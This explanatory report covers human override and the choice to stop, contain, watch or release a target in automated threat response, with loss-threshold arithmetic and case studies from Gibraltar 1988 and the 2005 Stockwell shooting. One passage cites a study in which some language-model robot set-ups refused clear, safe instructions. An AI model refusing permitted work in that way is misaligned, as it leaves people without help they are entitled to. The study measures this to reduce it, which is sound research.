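# Human override and the choice to stop or contain in automated threat response when identity is uncertain

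## The decision to intervene and the ways it can be wrong

Automated threat response is the use of machines to detect danger and prompt or begin a reaction to it. Police forces use cameras that read number plates and compare faces with lists of wanted people. Air defence crews use radar and computers that sort aircraft into friendly, neutral and hostile. Companies install software that monitors their networks for signs of a break-in. In each field the machine produces an *alert*, a message that something matches a threat. An alert is evidence, and it becomes an *identification* only with the further judgment that the thing detected is a particular person or object, or belongs to a class such as "hostile aircraft".

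That judgment can be wrong, and acting on it can injure or kill someone. Leaving a real threat alone can do the same. Much therefore depends on how much checking can be done between the alert and the intervention, and on whether a milder measure can contain the situation while a person checks.

Suppose a camera at the entrance to a ferry port photographs a blue hatchback. Software reads the number plate and finds it on a police list. The car's registered keeper is a man wanted for armed robbery, and the record warns that he may have a gun. The car joins a boarding lane with one man at the wheel.

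### From sensor to responder

The *sensor* here is the camera, which supplies an image, a time and a place. If mud covers part of the plate, nobody later in the process can recover the missing character from that image, though somebody can walk over and look at the car.

The *classifier*, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, turns the image into a string of characters and compares the string with the list. It has no information about who is driving or whether the list is up to date. Engineers can change how close a match must be to count.

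The alert then appears on a screen in the control room, and the screen's layout limits what anyone can check. An operator who sees the photograph beside the record may notice that the software misread a dirty B as an 8, but cannot check for such an error if the screen shows only "wanted, armed".

The *reviewer* is the operator who can dismiss the alert, telephone the force that made the record, or escalate it. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. The *commander*, say a duty inspector, chooses the response. The inspector knows which officers are nearby, what powers they have and who else is in the lane, but has probably not seen the photograph. The *responders* are the two officers walking towards the boarding lane. They are the first people in the chain to see the driver, but they may know least about how the alert arose. They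 can still change how close they go, what they say to him and whether they use force.

Doubt can get lost as information passes down this chain. "Plate matches, one character unclear" becomes "the wanted man's car", and then "armed robber in lane four", without anyone lying. The College of Policing's *Armed deployment*, the official guidance for British firearms operations, warns commanders that information may be wrong or based on assumption. When they have to brief officers on incomplete information, they may need to explain whether it is fact or assumption, and whether it is reliable and current. According to the College, the tone and content of a briefing can influence how officers perceive a threat a few minutes later.

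Computer security follows the same chain with different job titles. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), by the American standards agency NIST, technical tools filter a very large number of events down to a subset that people can review. Incident handlers verify that an attack has occurred, and an organisation's leadership may reserve drastic decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service. But NIST also suggests letting antivirus software and similar tools automatically quarantine a file or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. The alert then triggers the response directly, and the reviewer and the commander act either beforehand, when they choose the settings, or afterwards, when they look at what the tool did.

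### Three questions about identity

"Have we identified him?" covers three questions, and officers can get one right and another wrong.

A decision to intervene can be wrong about who the person is, what an object is, or whether the record is still true. The driver may be the wanted man or someone who bought the car from him last month. The dark object on the passenger seat may be a pistol or a phone, and the wanted man with a phone is a different problem from a stranger with a pistol. A court may have withdrawn the warrant last week while the entry stayed on the list.

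American police have a rule for the first and the last of these. The National Crime Information Center is a national database of wanted and missing people, stolen property and similar records, and police call a match in it a "hit". Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020), the agency that entered a record must confirm it before another agency makes an arrest or seizes property based on it. The entering agency must confirm both that the person or property is identical to the one in the record and that the warrant or theft report is still valid and outstanding. Where the question arises, it also decides whether it wants the person extradited. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Warrant Validation Procedures for Records Personnel*, records need routine rechecking because an inaccurate or invalid one may lead to police action against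 the wrong person or endanger an officer.

Armed forces also distinguish between who a target is and what it is. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, a "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank, which is a class. Records go out of date on a battlefield too, and faster. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

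The remedy depends on which question was answered wrongly. A sharper camera fixes a misread plate, but finding out that a car has changed hands requires checking the driver and his papers. Only the court or the force that holds the record can confirm whether a warrant has lapsed.

### Two errors and four responses

A *false alarm* treats a harmless target as a threat, and a *miss* treats a threat as harmless. With a given camera and program, reducing one tends to increase the other. If the port's software requires every character to match, it misses the robber when mud obscures a character on his plate. If it accepts one wrong character, it catches him but also flags every innocent car whose plate differs from his by one character. The proportion of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system looks at.

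Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, argues that no system, human or algorithmic, can eliminate both false alarms and missed threats, so somebody has to choose a balance. NIST similarly calls for tuning network monitoring until both kinds of error fall to acceptable levels. Neither source specifies an acceptable level, and no single level can suit the whole chain of response, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while an officer with a drawn gun who believes the same alarm can kill someone.

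What an error costs depends on the response, and there are four to choose from.

To *stop* a target is to immediately end its freedom to act, by arrest, force, shooting it down or shutting it off. Officers can release someone they arrested by mistake, but they cannot undo a shooting. The College of Policing expects commanders to offer explanations, and sometimes an apology, after armed operations that alarm innocent people. An administrator can usually restore a disabled account, but not the hours of work its owner lost.

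To *contain* a target is to limit where it can go or what it can do while someone checks its identity. For the College, this means isolating a person or limiting their movement with a cordon, which may stay still or travel with them. One benefit is time to plan. For NIST, containment means preventing an incident from expanding. At the port, leaving the barrier down could be enough to contain the car.

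To *watch* is to observe the target without limiting it. The other responses remain available as long as the target stays in view, but the target is also free to act. NIST describes security teams that divert an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of the real system, to gather evidence. It warns that the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain wider access or compromise other machines.

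To *let go* is to end the intervention. This is the easiest of the four to reverse if someone can find the target again, but that may take years once the ferry has docked in another country.

| Response at the port | If the driver is the wrong man | If he is the armed robber |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | He loses his liberty for some hours, or, if officers shoot, perhaps his life | The threat ends, if the officers succeed |
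| Contain | He loses some time and possibly his sailing | He cannot leave, but he can still hurt people inside the cordon |
| Watch | He may never notice | He can act, and officers may lose him |
| Let go | He catches his ferry | He escapes |

Some American police rules separate containing a person from stopping them by requiring more evidence for an arrest than for a detention. The Illinois State Police let an officer treat a database hit alone as reasonable grounds for detaining a person at the scene, but the officer has probable cause for an arrest only after documented confirmation from the agency that made the record. The Wisconsin Department of Justice likewise tells officers that a hit alone is not probable cause, only one fact to add to others. The distinction is less clear in practice, because "detention" can cover both a driver asked to wait in his seat and a driver face down in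 handcuffs, who has lost nearly as much freedom as someone under arrest.

### Override, and the human in or on the loop

An *override* is a human decision that replaces or cancels what the system recommended or began. Examples include an operator dismissing an alert, an inspector raising a barrier that came down automatically, and an officer detaining a driver the system had cleared.

With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person's approval, so the barrier stays up until the operator presses a button. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless the person supervising it intervenes, so the barrier drops by itself and the operator can lift it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or out of the room, the first system does nothing and the second acts anyway.

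DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA and takes the modern definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on armed robots. The Pentagon instead calls weapons *semi-autonomous* if they engage only targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly a human in the loop. Its *operator-supervised autonomous* weapons select and engage targets themselves, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive that defines these categories within 90 days, so later editions may word them differently.

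DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop vocabulary, and two of the objections apply to any system of this kind. First, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process you mean. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the port's operator is on the loop for the barrier, but every arrest still needs an officer's decision, so the port could truthfully say it has a human in the loop. Second, "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so the phrase covers even an operator who approves every alert without reading it.

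A label such as "on the loop" also depends on how the machine is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones, which the defence company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. The same hardware could wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator intervenes, and policy determines which it does. It is therefore more useful to ask what happens, for a particular action, if the person does nothing.

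### Hours, minutes and seconds

If the ferry sails at midnight and it is now six o'clock, there is time for a person to approve each step. The College of Policing puts waiting first on its list of options, and the test is whether delay would increase the danger to anyone. It hardly would while the driver is dozing in a parked car. The reviewer can phone the force that holds the record, and a plain-clothes officer can walk past and look at the driver's face.

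U.S. Department of Justice rules give an agency ten minutes to answer an urgent confirmation request and an hour to answer a routine one. If boarding starts in four minutes, even an urgent answer could arrive six minutes after the car has driven aboard. Keeping the barrier down until the answer arrives holds the car with little inconvenience to an innocent driver. Containment serves mainly to give the check time to finish.

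Then the driver gets out and reaches into a bag. The officers cannot make a telephone call in the next two seconds. Whether the warrant is still valid no longer matters to them, and who he is matters much less than it did. They now have to judge what is in his hand, based on what they see, what the briefing led them to expect and where they stand. Officers behind cover thirty metres away have longer to look than officers at the car door, so the commander made part of the decision when placing them.

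How much to leave to a machine depends on whether its action can be reversed as well as how quickly it must act. A person can raise a barrier or release a laptop from quarantine within minutes, so the system can reasonably act first and let someone check later, but no one can reverse an interceptor missile's strike. Even so, some defences leave no time for approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 article on the war in Ukraine, argues that requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand, though it gives no casualty figures for the comparison. It recommends keeping human approval for slow decisions with high stakes. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need if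 they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break off or get further input from its operator.

Santoro's Modern War Institute essay goes further, arguing that a last-moment override is least reliable where people most want it, when time is short and the harm permanent. In calmer settings somebody can notice an error and revisit it, but under fire the operator is tired, rushed and looking at the same data as the machine. The judgment that matters is therefore made earlier, when people set the balance between false alarms and misses. The essay supports this with reasoning but no measurements, and the reasoning depends on the operator having no information that the system lacks. That may be nearly true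 for someone watching the same radar track as the computer, but it is false for the officer in the boarding lane, who can see the man's hand, which the camera at the gate cannot capture.

Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn, arguing that a situation too novel for the model would defeat a stressed human as well. That may be true, but if neither can tell what the target is, that is a reason to prefer a reversible response wherever one exists. One exists at the port, but often not against an incoming missile. In that case, people make most of the decision in advance, when they choose how to balance the possible errors.

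## Choosing between stopping, containing, watching and letting go

Suppose the duty inspector at the ferry port thinks there is a 30% chance that the man in the blue hatchback is the armed robber. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can produce such a figure. It starts from the odds that the base rate gives and multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence is if he is the robber than if he is not. The driver is probably somebody else, but stopping him may still be right, because letting an armed robber onto a ferry is much worse than delaying a stranger. The standard method is to put a number on how bad each outcome would be, then pick the response with the lowest average loss given the probabilities.

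### A table of losses

| Response | Loss if the driver is harmless | Loss if he is the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 5 |
| Contain | 3 | 15 |
| Let go | 0 | 100 |

The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the values matter. "Stop" means an armed arrest, which puts people in some danger even when the driver is the right man. "Contain" means keeping the barrier down with officers nearby.

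Let p be the probability that he is the robber. The expected loss of each response is the average of its two entries, weighted by how likely each one is:

- Stop: 20(1 − p) + 5p = 20 − 15p
- Contain: 3(1 − p) + 15p = 3 + 12p
- Let go: 100p

At 30% these come to 15.5 for stopping, 6.6 for containing and 30 for letting go, so the inspector should keep the barrier down. The best response changes where two of the expressions are equal. Letting go and containing tie when 100p = 3 + 12p, so p = 3/88, or about 3%. Containing and stopping tie when 3 + 12p = 20 − 15p, so p = 17/27, or about 63%. The inspector should let the car go below 3%, hold it between 3% and 63%, and order an arrest above 63%.

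The 100 assigned to letting a robber go does not affect the upper cut-off of 63%. If it rose to 1,000 because the man was planning a massacre on board, the lower cut-off would fall from 3% to 0.3% and the upper one would not move. A worse possible disaster is therefore a reason to hold more people on weaker evidence, but not to arrest more of them, as long as the containment works.

Doctors have used this kind of rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the higher one, and orders a test in between. Mathematicians call the general version a three-way decision. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies it to a bank that can approve a loan, reject it or send it for review. With a loss of 100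 for a default and 5 or 10 for a review, the bank should reject applicants whose chance of being safe is 29% or less, review those above 29% and up to 95%, and approve the rest.

There is some experimental evidence that the arithmetic works better than asking a decision-maker to keep the penalties in mind. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) used it to decide whether a robot controlled by a language model should carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. The penalty was 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. On household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28 per decision, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that told the model the penalties. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In new settings, it was significantly better in only about half of the comparisons,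 though never significantly worse. The tests covered only written decisions by small models, not the movements of a robot.

A simpler version of Derner's method estimated its confidence by asking the model the same question ten times and counting the answers, which were often unanimous. With two of the six model set-ups, that version never carried out a clear instruction. Cut-offs are of little use to someone whose evidence comes only as yes or no, like a port operator whose screen shows only "wanted, armed".

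### When containment leaks

The 15 for containing a real robber assumes that the barrier and the officers mostly hold him. Suppose instead that he is sitting among forty waiting cars and the port has two officers on duty. Containing him might then cost 60. The expected loss of containing becomes 3 + 57p, and the range in which it is the best response shrinks from both ends:

| Loss from containing a real threat | Let go below | Contain between | Stop above |
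|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 3% and 63% | 63% |
| 60 | 7% | 7% and 24% | 24% |
| 86 or more | 17% | never | 17% |

At 30%, the inspector should now order the arrest because the cordon is poor, even though nobody has learned anything new about the driver. At a loss of about 86, the two cut-offs meet at 17%, and at any higher loss containing is never the best choice. Four more officers may therefore help an innocent driver as much as a sharper camera would.

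Several things make containment leak. A person with a bomb can set it off inside the cordon, and the sight of the cordon may be what prompts it. A missile in flight cannot be held anywhere while someone checks it, so a crew has little besides watching it, shooting it down or letting it come. In a crowd, the people the cordon is supposed to protect are inside it, and moving them takes time and may alert the target. With too few officers the cordon has gaps, or it forms too late. (Isolating a computer account is near the other extreme, since it is quick and easy to reverse.)

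Containment also harms the innocent people inside it, occasionally severely. The European Court of Human Rights' *Bubbins v. the United Kingdom* (2003) concerns Michael Fitzgerald, who came home drunk to his flat in Bedford in February 1998 and climbed in through a window because he had left his keys in a pub. His girlfriend took him for a burglar and called the police. He confronted them from inside with what looked like a gun, more officers arrived, and after a two-hour siege one of them shot him dead. The gun was an imitation. According to the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2007)101* (2007), the Court found that the police had organised the operation so as to minimise risk, and that the gun justified the force, but it faulted Britain for giving his sister no effective way to seek compensation for his death. A containment that was well run by the Court's standard therefore still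 ended in the death of a man who had been mistaken for a burglar in his own home.

A loss of 3 for containing a harmless person leaves out the chance that containment kills them. If one containment in 200 killed an innocent person (surely too high a rate for car parks) and each such death counted as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would rise from 3 to 8. The inspector should then let the car go at any probability up to about 9%.

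### What a check is worth

Most of the value of containment comes from what people find out while it lasts. Suppose the police force that entered the robber's record can establish who the driver is in ten minutes. Holding the car that long causes a loss of 3, whoever is in it. If the driver is a stranger, the barrier goes up and he can leave, and if he is the robber, officers arrest him, which adds a loss of 5. The expected loss is therefore 3 + 5p, where p is the probability that he is the robber, compared with 3 + 12p for holding him with no answer on the way.

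When the inspector is 30% sure, the telephone call cuts the expected loss from 6.6 to 4.5. It also raises the threshold for arresting without waiting from 63% to 85%. The call helps most at 63%, where containing and arresting would otherwise have equal expected losses. It doesn't help an inspector who is already 90% sure or only 1% sure.

A check is useful only if its result arrives before the inspector has to release the cars and could change the decision. Suppose an officer walks past the car and reports either "could be him", which would raise the inspector's estimate from 30% to 50%, or "doesn't look like him", which would lower it to 10%. Under the first table, the inspector keeps the barrier down either way, so the walk gains nothing unless it leads to another check. Medicine has the same rule. According to the MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a doctor who is not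 yet sure enough to treat should test when a positive result would push the probability of disease above the level for treatment.

Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests return a number, and that a doctor can set the threshold for "positive" higher or lower depending on how likely the disease already is. The standard medical model treats every test as simply positive or negative, which makes tests look less useful than they are, so doctors who follow it test too little. A face-comparison score is also a number, so a control room that sees the score can get more from the same check than one that sees only "match".

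Police sometimes act without checking even when they have time to. Early one morning in October 1999, officers in Liverpool broke into the Keegan family's home, wrongly believing that an armed robber lived there. According to Garden Court Chambers, in *European Court of Human Rights to order government to pay compensation*, the police had not effectively taken basic steps to verify the link between the address and the crime, so the Court did not accept the raid as proportionate. In this report's terms, the police chose to stop when a basic check was available that could have changed the decision.

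### Watching

Watching without restricting is the weakest form of containment. It barely affects a harmless person, and it protects against a real threat only because someone can step in later. Suppose the loss from watching is 0.5 if the driver is harmless and 50 if he is the robber. If watching is added to the first table, it is the best response when the probability that he is the robber is between about 1% and 7%, where the inspector would otherwise have let the car go or held it.

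The weakness of watching is that the target chooses where to go. The inspector loses little by watching the hatchback while it stands in the lane with the barrier down, but a man walking through a town may reach somewhere containment cannot work before the watchers are sure who he is.

### Gibraltar, 1988

That is roughly what happened in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. Early in 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities learned that the IRA, the armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack on Gibraltar. They expected a car bomb at a military ceremony on 8 March. The suspects were Daniel McCann and Mairead Farrell, both convicted of explosives offences, and Sean Savage, whom the security services described as an expert bomb-maker. Soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit,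 came to help the local police arrest them.

The authorities had photographs of all three and knew their names and aliases, but they decided to let them in. The plan was to arrest them only once all three were present and identified and had parked a car they meant to leave behind. An earlier arrest might alert other members of the group and leave too little evidence for a trial. Nobody at the border slowed the traffic or checked every passport, for fear of alerting the suspects.

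Savage, McCann and Farrell came two days early, on the Sunday. At about 12.45 a man parked a white Renault where the soldiers in the ceremony would assemble. He fiddled with something between the seats before getting out, and none of the watchers could say for certain who he was. One of them recognised him as Savage only after two o'clock. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot at about 2.30, and twenty minutes later all three were looking at the car.

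The police considered an arrest at that moment. The acting deputy commissioner asked whether anyone had positively identified the suspects and was told there was "80% identification". Then the three walked off, some officers wondered whether this was only a reconnaissance trip, and the police held back. All three identities were confirmed at about 3.25. The police commissioner handed control to the soldiers, immediately took it back to have the identities checked again, and got an answer almost at once.

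Meanwhile an army bomb-disposal adviser had looked at the outside of the Renault for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a newish car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule out a bomb. The four soldiers who were to make the arrest believed that there was a bomb, that it was radio-controlled, that any of the three suspects might be carrying the transmitter, and that pressing a single button would set it off.

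At 3.40 the commissioner signed control over to the army. Within minutes, as two of the soldiers closed in on McCann and Farrell, a police car sounded its siren. The police had recalled the car to transport the prisoners, and its crew did not know about the arrest. McCann looked round and moved his hand across his body. Farrell reached for her handbag. Both soldiers fired, thinking the suspects were reaching for the button. Seconds later, near a tunnel nearby, the other two soldiers shot Savage as he spun round. The three suspects had about 29 bullet wounds in total, 16 of them Savage's.

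None of them had a weapon or a transmitter, and the Renault held no bomb. Two days later Spanish police found another car in Marbella with 64 kg of explosive in the boot, along with detonators and two timers. Nobody had primed or connected the device.

The authorities identified the suspects correctly but were wrong about what they were carrying and doing that afternoon. The soldiers' assessment depended on five conditions: a bomb was already in the car, it worked by radio, one of the three suspects had the transmitter, one press would detonate it, and the suspects were willing to press it when challenged. The soldiers acted as though all five were certain, but if each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 33%.

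The cordon had gaps as well. The evacuation plan was for the Monday or Tuesday, and nobody had distributed it to the other officers. The British government told the Court that a shortage of people delayed the start of sealing off the area around the car until twenty minutes after the bomb-disposal adviser's report.

An inquest jury in Gibraltar found by nine to two that the killings were lawful. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did, found by eleven to six that there was no breach. In September 1995 the Court found a breach by ten votes to nine, but it rejected the families' claim that the killings were planned. It accepted that the four soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and held that their actions did not in themselves breach the right to life.

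The breach lay in the planning and control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects in, though the majority thought the danger to the people of Gibraltar outweighed the risk of having too little evidence for a trial. The authorities had also made too little allowance for their intelligence being wrong, even though an early visit was as consistent with reconnaissance as with a bomb. And they had passed guesses to the soldiers as certainties, knowing the soldiers were trained to keep firing until the target was dead.

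The majority's criticism of the decision not to arrest the suspects at the border is weaker than it looks. Savage had apparently driven in unrecognised, and officers expected to have only 10 to 15 seconds to look at each car. An arrest there would have needed a slower queue and a check of every passport, and if the Renault had held a bomb, challenging him there would also have been dangerous. The nine dissenting judges added that police might have had to release the three for lack of evidence, leaving them free to try again. The criticism of how the information was passed on is harder to answer, because passing on "we cannot rule out a bomb" in those words would have had no downside.

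### Shooting on a probability

The most serious objection to the method is that nobody may be shot on a probability alone. If the loss from killing a harmless person is set at 1,000, the loss from a bomb in a crowd is set at 20,000, and no cordon can prevent the explosion, shooting has the lowest expected loss whenever p is above about 5%. Close to that cut-off, nineteen out of every twenty people shot would be harmless. Hardly anyone would accept such a policy, and the law in most of Europe forbids it.

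Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to use potentially deadly force only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from custody, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The force must be strictly proportionate to the purpose. An officer's mistaken use of force can still be lawful if the officer honestly believed it was needed and had what seemed good reasons at the time. Similarly, under the police firearms guide attached to the Gibraltar operation, a briefing that a criminal is desperate and dangerous "does not of itself justify shooting at him".

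In its guide to the case law on Article 2, the European Court of Human Rights explains that police may not use lethal force to arrest someone who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent crime, even if he would otherwise escape. The test is therefore not a cut-off, because no amount of weight given to preventing his escape can count towards shooting him. The guide also lists *Pârvu v. Romania* (2022), in which police mistook a man for a dangerous fugitive and an officer shot him in the head during a planned operation to capture the fugitive. The Court did not find the force absolutely necessary.

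The reply to the objection is that the table adds caution. Officers first ask whether the law allows force, given what they can see the person doing and whether anything milder would work. If it does, they then weigh the losses, which can still rule force out. An inspector who is 70% sure is above the cut-off for an arrest but still needs legal grounds for one, just as an American officer with an unconfirmed database hit does. An inspector who is 40% sure and has the grounds should still keep the barrier down and make the call.

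This reply is sound for arrests and for most shootings. It is weaker when there may be a bomb, because "good reasons" for a belief must have something to do with how likely the belief is to be true. The nine dissenting judges in *McCann* reasoned much like the decision-makers described in the objection. With a possible bomb in the middle of town, they thought it would have been reckless to plan for anything but the worst case. They also thought the soldiers would have had to act the same way whether they had heard "suspect bomb" or "bomb". This is an expected-loss argument in which one possible outcome carries a very large loss.

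The dissenters may well have been right about the situation on the pavement at 3.45, and all nineteen judges cleared the soldiers. But the number in that cell was so large partly because the authorities had earlier let the suspects reach the town centre and left the cordon unprepared. The Court's guide describes a similar approach to hostage rescues, where judges examine an operation more closely if the authorities had time to prepare it, and expect more protection against a danger they could foresee.

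It therefore makes sense to fill in the table during planning, while several responses are still available. Derner describes the losses in the robot study as a preference, not an estimate, and the same is true here. No experiment can determine how many delayed ferry passengers equal one dead stranger. Someone who can answer for that figure afterwards should set it, not an officer who has two seconds to look at a moving hand.

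## Planning a containment: the Stockwell operation of 2005

A containment works only if people are in place before the target moves and have agreed how to respond to each thing they might learn about the target's identity. On 22 July 2005 London's Metropolitan Police set out to contain a block of flats, and officers were watching the door by 06:04. At 10:06 two firearms officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician with no connection to terrorism, on an Underground train at Stockwell station.

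The fullest account is *Stockwell One*, published in November 2007 by the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), which then investigated police shootings in England and Wales. The IPCC gathered nearly 890 witness statements, according to *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), a European Court of Human Rights judgment on a complaint by de Menezes's cousin. But the police had not recorded the briefings or what people said in the control room, so much of the story depends on memory.

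### The threat and the plan

On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus. On 21 July other men tried to do the same, but their bombs failed to explode. Police explosives officers concluded that the devices were real, and commanders feared that the men would regroup the next morning and try again. The official threat level was "critical" for the first time, and the public was phoning in hundreds of reports of possible suicide bombers.

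Police found a gym card in one abandoned rucksack. It was in the name of Hussain Osman, and the gym's records listed his address as 21 Scotia Road in Tulse Hill, south London. A second suspect used the same address. Their gym photographs were a good match for men in security camera footage, and the second suspect's car was parked near the flats.

Flat 21 shared its front door with eight other flats, including number 17, where de Menezes lived. The gym card was therefore good evidence about the building but didn't show whether any particular person leaving it was likely to be a suspect. If eighteen adults lived there, two of them the suspects, and all were equally likely to go out, one departure in nine would be a suspect's.

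Commander John McDowall presented his strategy at about 06:50. Officers would secretly watch the door, follow anyone who left, and stop them when it was safe. They would do this a short way off, so that nobody still inside would notice. They would arrest a suspect and ask a neighbour about the layout of the building. The plan did not require anyone to recognise Osman on the doorstep, because the police meant to stop everyone who left.

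The plan required surveillance officers to watch and follow people, specialist firearms officers to stop them, and anti-terrorist detectives to question them, but only the surveillance officers were there in time.

| Time | At the flats, then with de Menezes | The firearms team |
|---|---|---|
| 05:05 | | A Special Branch officer asks for a team at Scotia Road. The night-duty team goes to Scotland Yard and waits on standby |
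| 06:04 | Surveillance begins | |
| 07:45 | Residents have begun to leave | The day team gets its first briefing, at its base |
| 08:45 | | Second briefing, at a police station two miles from the flats |
| 09:33 | De Menezes leaves for work | On the way to a holding point near the flats |
| 09:39 | He is on a bus to Brixton | |
| 09:47 | He gets off, makes a call and runs back to the same bus | Hears soon afterwards that he is the suspect, and sets off after him |
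| 10:03 | He enters Stockwell station | Still driving |
| 10:06 | He dies in the train | Two officers fire |

Six people left the flats before de Menezes. The surveillance officers could only watch them, and nobody stopped any of them. Elsewhere in its report, the IPCC gives the number as eight, which seems to include people who left later.

The IPCC never discovered why the firearms team was so late. McDowall told investigators that he had expected a team to go to Scotia Road, but that the firearms department decided how and where to send it. The night-duty team had instructions to stay on standby. Nobody seems to have set a time by which armed officers had to be outside the flats, so nobody noticed that they were late.

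Before de Menezes came out, one surveillance team leader warned the control room that the firearms officers were too far away and that a suspect could easily reach a bus. His colleagues asked the control room to suspend the local buses and assumed it had done so. But Commander Cressida Dick, who was running the operation from Scotland Yard, had kept the buses in service because she thought empty bus stops might alert the suspects.

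### Gold, silver, bronze and a fourth role

British police divide command of a large operation into three levels. The *gold* commander sets the aims and limits, the *silver* commander turns them into a plan and runs it, and *bronze* commanders each lead a group of officers carrying out part of it. The levels are meant to describe roles rather than ranks.

McDowall was gold commander. A detective chief inspector, whom the IPCC calls "C", was silver commander for Scotia Road, and the national firearms manual gave silver final responsibility for managing an armed incident. But the police had also appointed Dick as *designated senior officer*, a post that came from a procedure called Operation Kratos.

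The Metropolitan Police had developed Kratos after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to deal with suspected suicide bombers. Armed officers ordinarily begin an arrest with a challenge, but a bomber who realises that police have recognised him may set off the device at once and kill everyone nearby. The force's lawyers advised that officers could lawfully kill a suspected bomber as a last resort. Kratos gave that decision to a small group of senior officers.

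A draft written on 21 July 2005 divides the procedure into three stages:

1. *Assessed.* Police weigh a report that someone may be a suicide bomber.
2. *Suspected.* The report looks serious enough to call a designated senior officer to the control room.
3. *Declared.* The designated senior officer, and nobody else, can declare a Kratos incident. That officer then sets the strategy and decides what action to take, including armed intervention.

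Requiring a named person to take a distinct step before the most extreme response becomes available is a sensible way to guard an irreversible decision. But the police did not issue the draft until 27 July. One existing procedure covered sudden sightings by the public, and another, Operation C, covered planned public events. The hunt at Scotia Road fit neither, and Dick drew on both.

She had missed the first 25 minutes of McDowall's briefing because someone had given her the wrong location, and she never met C in person that morning. C had no training in Kratos and had not worked with her before. Both understood that she was in charge, so in practice she was silver and C was her commander on the ground. Police forces elsewhere disagreed about whether a designated senior officer counted as gold or silver, and about whether that officer or silver would authorise a shooting.

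Dick never declared a Kratos incident and never ordered anyone to kill the man. But the firearms officers knew a designated senior officer was in place, because their briefing had mentioned it to reassure them. One later said he believed he was in a Kratos incident. Sitting in the back of a police car, he could not reliably tell the second stage from the third.

### How "possible" became "definitely"

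When de Menezes came out at 09:33, the officer watching the door from a parked van was urinating into a container and could not film him. The officer radioed that it would be worth someone else having a look. The van could not send pictures to the control room anyway, so nobody there compared de Menezes's face with the photographs.

The officers who followed Jean Charles de Menezes saw him only briefly or from an angle. The leader of the mobile surveillance team, whom the IPCC calls "James", glimpsed him shortly before 09:39 and thought him a good possible likeness of Osman. "Harry", who saw him at about the same time, could not identify him as Osman. "Ivor" rode on the same bus and could not say whether he was Osman. By 09:42 the control room was describing him as someone who "may or may not" be the suspect. At 09:46 the officer taking notes for Dick's firearms adviser wrote that the man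 was not identical to the suspect and that the team would return to the flats.

A minute later de Menezes got off at Brixton, walked about twenty metres, used his phone and ran back to the same bus. The innocent explanation is that the Underground was not running there. He was late for a job and rang a colleague that morning to say he would have to come by bus. "Laurence" drove past, saw de Menezes's whole face for a split second and told James he did not think it was Osman. Another officer, ten metres away, thought he looked similar to the photograph.

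The control room received different information. Dick's note-taker recorded what she heard from the officer monitoring the surveillance radio: "They think it is him and he is very, very jumpy." The leader of the firearms team heard over the radio that it was "definitely our man". Yet the IPCC found that none of the surveillance officers had positively identified him, and none remembered anyone claiming to have done so. Harry had thought him wary near the flats, but no surveillance officer reported nervous behaviour at Brixton. He remained an unidentified male in the typed log on the control room's big screen throughout.

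This could have happened without anyone lying. James reported his own view to his superiors but left out the doubts of two of his officers. Between twenty and thirty people were working in the control room, and some said they had to shout to be heard, although Dick thought the room was operating well. C, who was listening to the same radio at the firearms team's holding point, was certain he had heard a positive identification.

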